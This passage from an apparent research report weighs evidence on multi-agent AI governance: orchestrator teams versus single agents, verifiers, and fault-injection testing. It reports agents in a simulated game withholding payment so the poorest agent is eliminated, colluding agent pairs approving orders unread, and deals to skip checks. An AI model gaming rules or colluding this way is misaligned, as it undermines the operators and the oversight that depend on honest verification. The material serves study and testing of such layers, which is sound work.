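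The averages combine very different results from different tasks. In financial analysis, an orchestrator raised success from 35% to 63%, because its workers could research regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item, while a team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that all of them could already see. Ordering monitors is closer to crafting, because most steps need the result of the previous step.

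Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. A limit like this is plausible under the formula, because a better agent leaves fewer failures to prevent. In 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a set of tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent. However, each pairing had only 20 tasks, and comparing the single agent with the best of four teams favours the teams.

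Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service and published their plan in advance. Simulated customers contacted an airline, a shop or a phone company and dealt with either a single agent or a team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser, all running on the same model. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two pairings where the rule clearly predicted a gain, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points.

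A team like this could be worth using if it prevented wrong changes to customer records, but it had no measurable effect on those errors. More conversations failed because the team used up its computing budget or never made a change the customer needed. In the formula, $c$ was close to zero for the failures that mattered most, and $q$ was large.

Part of this came from a fault in how the team was built. The orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of the orders it received exactly as written. After a correction, it did so for 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment. The results are therefore better evidence against this particular team than against teams in general. When a different model simulated the customer, the tie also became a 10-point win for the team.

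Most of the models in both studies are small or old. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compares a single agent with a team, both using GPT-6.1 Sol, on planning the same eight electricity systems. The team's plans cost the same as the single agent's for five systems and slightly more for the other three. The comparison has only one pair of runs per system, but it gives no sign that a newer model makes the team worthwhile for this kind of task.

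### Changing one rule at a time

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, proposes a method for testing a single rule, such as one that pauses the lowest-scoring worker whenever an order is late. The tester changes only the sentence that states the rule, keeps the agents, their goals and the task the same, and attributes any change in behaviour to the rule change.

Chen tried this on a game in which three agents start with unequal shares of 12 units of wealth and must together pay a fixed target amount into a fund within three rounds. If the fund is still short after the last round, the game eliminates everyone. The rule decides what happens if the fund is short after an earlier round. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, covering 228 combinations of starting wealth and target. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated for four of the models.

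| Eliminated after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end | 41% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| A random agent | 16% | 40% | 13% | 21% |
| The agent the others vote out | 18% | 76% | 13% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 16% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 29% | 58% |

Suppose three agents own 1, 5 and 6 units and must together pay 10. If the rule eliminates the poorest agent, the two richer agents can pay nothing in the first round, wait for the poorest to be eliminated, and then pay the 10 units themselves. In one game, an agent described this plan in its written reasoning.

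The first row leaves only the final penalty, so it is close to having no penalty layer. Five of the seven models lost almost no agents under it, so the earlier penalties introduced nearly all of their losses under the other rules. But for Gemini 3 Pro, eliminating the richest agent prevented most of the losses. The same rule can therefore prevent losses with one model and cause them with another. Only the rule that targets the poorest agent looked bad throughout, because it was never clearly the safest choice for any model in any of the 228 settings.

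Chen also removed the sentence that named the target but left the rule in force. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the share of games in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81% to 22%. Chen concludes that agents exploit a target because it is named. But removing the sentence also hid who would bear the loss, so no agent could know that it was safe to pay nothing. When Chen kept this information and only toned down the language, the share barely changed (84% compared with 87%, in three-round games). Knowing who will lose therefore probably matters more than the rule's wording. Hiding the target protected the poorest much less in three-round games, where the share was 65%, because agents could work out the rule from the eliminations they saw.

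The game is much simpler than a real workflow. Its agents couldn't talk to each other and were instructed to survive and become the richest. Giving them a cooperative goal reduced the targeting to 68%. Chen therefore recommends that companies reuse the procedure on their own systems instead of relying on these figures.

### Tests for the company's own verifier

The most direct test is to rerun the same orders without the verifier, but this takes many runs. The company needs about 3,200 orders in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 8%. Many experiments on governance layers use ten runs per condition or fewer, which is enough to detect only very large effects. A fair comparison should also give the worker the compute that the verifier would have used, since the worker might catch its own mistakes with more time.

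The company can start more cheaply by letting the verifier judge real orders without the power to block them, then comparing its verdicts with what happened. This measures missed faults and wrongful rejections on the same orders, but it can't reveal failures that occur only when a rejection has consequences, such as an expired quote or a deal to skip the check. The company could then give the verifier power over small orders before large ones. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of staged testing, which starts with simulations and gradually increases the harm a failure could do. They also recommend combining several methods, because none is reliable enough alone.

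Planting known faults is a quicker way to estimate $c$. The company could mix 100 faulty orders with 100 correct ones and count how many of each the verifier rejects. If it rejects 60 of the faulty orders, $c$ is about 60%. The company can estimate part of $q$ from the correct orders. If 90% of real orders are correct and the verifier rejects 4.4% of these correct orders, it introduces failures in about 4% of all orders.

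Several tools can plant faults between agents as well as in their work. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compares matched runs with and without planted communication faults, because many such faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. The software in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) can delay a reply, corrupt a message, send a task to the wrong agent or reverse a safety check's result, and it records each fault it causes. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that logs faulty steps in the same format as normal ones, so two runs are easier to compare.

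Reversing a verdict is especially useful for the purchasing company. If software makes the verifier approve a bad order, the company can see whether the manager or an employee notices the problem or everyone relies on the approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests similar tests for other layers. In one, a fake worker cites an invented study to see whether a critic rejects it. In another, two agents agree on a wrong answer to see whether a vote or an independent critic catches the mistake.

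Planted faults can be easier to spot than natural ones, as Xu and Gao found with injected errors in agents' records, so $c$ may be lower in real use. The company can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes its workers have made.

Replacing the agents or wiping their memories, as Cahyono did with colluding pairs, helps show where a failure comes from. If new agents with empty memories start approving orders without reading them, the likely cause is the rules, the rewards or the model. If they don't, the old agents' shared history probably kept the habit going. Changing the model as well, while keeping the rules, shows whether the failure is specific to one model. The new agents need enough time to learn from each other, because a test that stops too early would miss failures like the one in Chen's three-round games.

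The company should also repeat the planted-fault test under a heavy workload, as it would for human reviewers. Suppose the verifier's catch rate falls from 60% to 30% when orders pile up. With $p$ and $q$ unchanged, the failure rate rises from the 8% that a test on a quiet day would show to 11%, which is worse than having no verifier. Yang and Shi's experiment is a rough parallel for agents, because it also included some teams with no limit on computing. Those teams at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens, so limited computing explained only part of the teams' poor results. The company would have to run its own test for a human reviewer or a verifier.

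### What can distort the results

Studies often use a language model to judge whether a run failed. Suppose the judge misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful runs. If a layer reduces the true failure rate from 10% to 8%, the measured rate falls from 12.5% to 11%. The measured drop is too small, but it is still a drop because the judge errs at the same rates with and without the layer.

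If adding a layer changes how often the judge errs, the measured effect can be the opposite of the true one. A verifier can look worse than it is if it makes the transcripts longer, or better than it is if the judge runs on a similar model and misses the same mistakes. The forecasting study and Chen's game avoid this problem in their main results because real events settled the forecasts and software counted the eliminations. The purchasing company can also measure most failures without a judge by counting late deliveries and overcharges.

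Artificial roles and dependence on one simulation are harder to correct. For example, the evidence that enforced market rules reduce signs of collusion comes from a single simulated market. Repeating a test a thousand times in the same simulation makes the estimate more precise, but it can't show whether the result depends on how someone wrote the roles. To find out, the company would need to reword the roles, use a different simulator and check the result against a small number of real orders.

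Results from older models can overstate or understate how much a layer helps with newer ones. A newer model may cause fewer of the failures the layer is meant to prevent, but it may also be better at exploiting the layer's rules. In Chen's game, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more agents than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku under all four rules that eliminated an agent between rounds. Under the rule that targets the poorest, its losses were 46%, compared with 19% for the older model.
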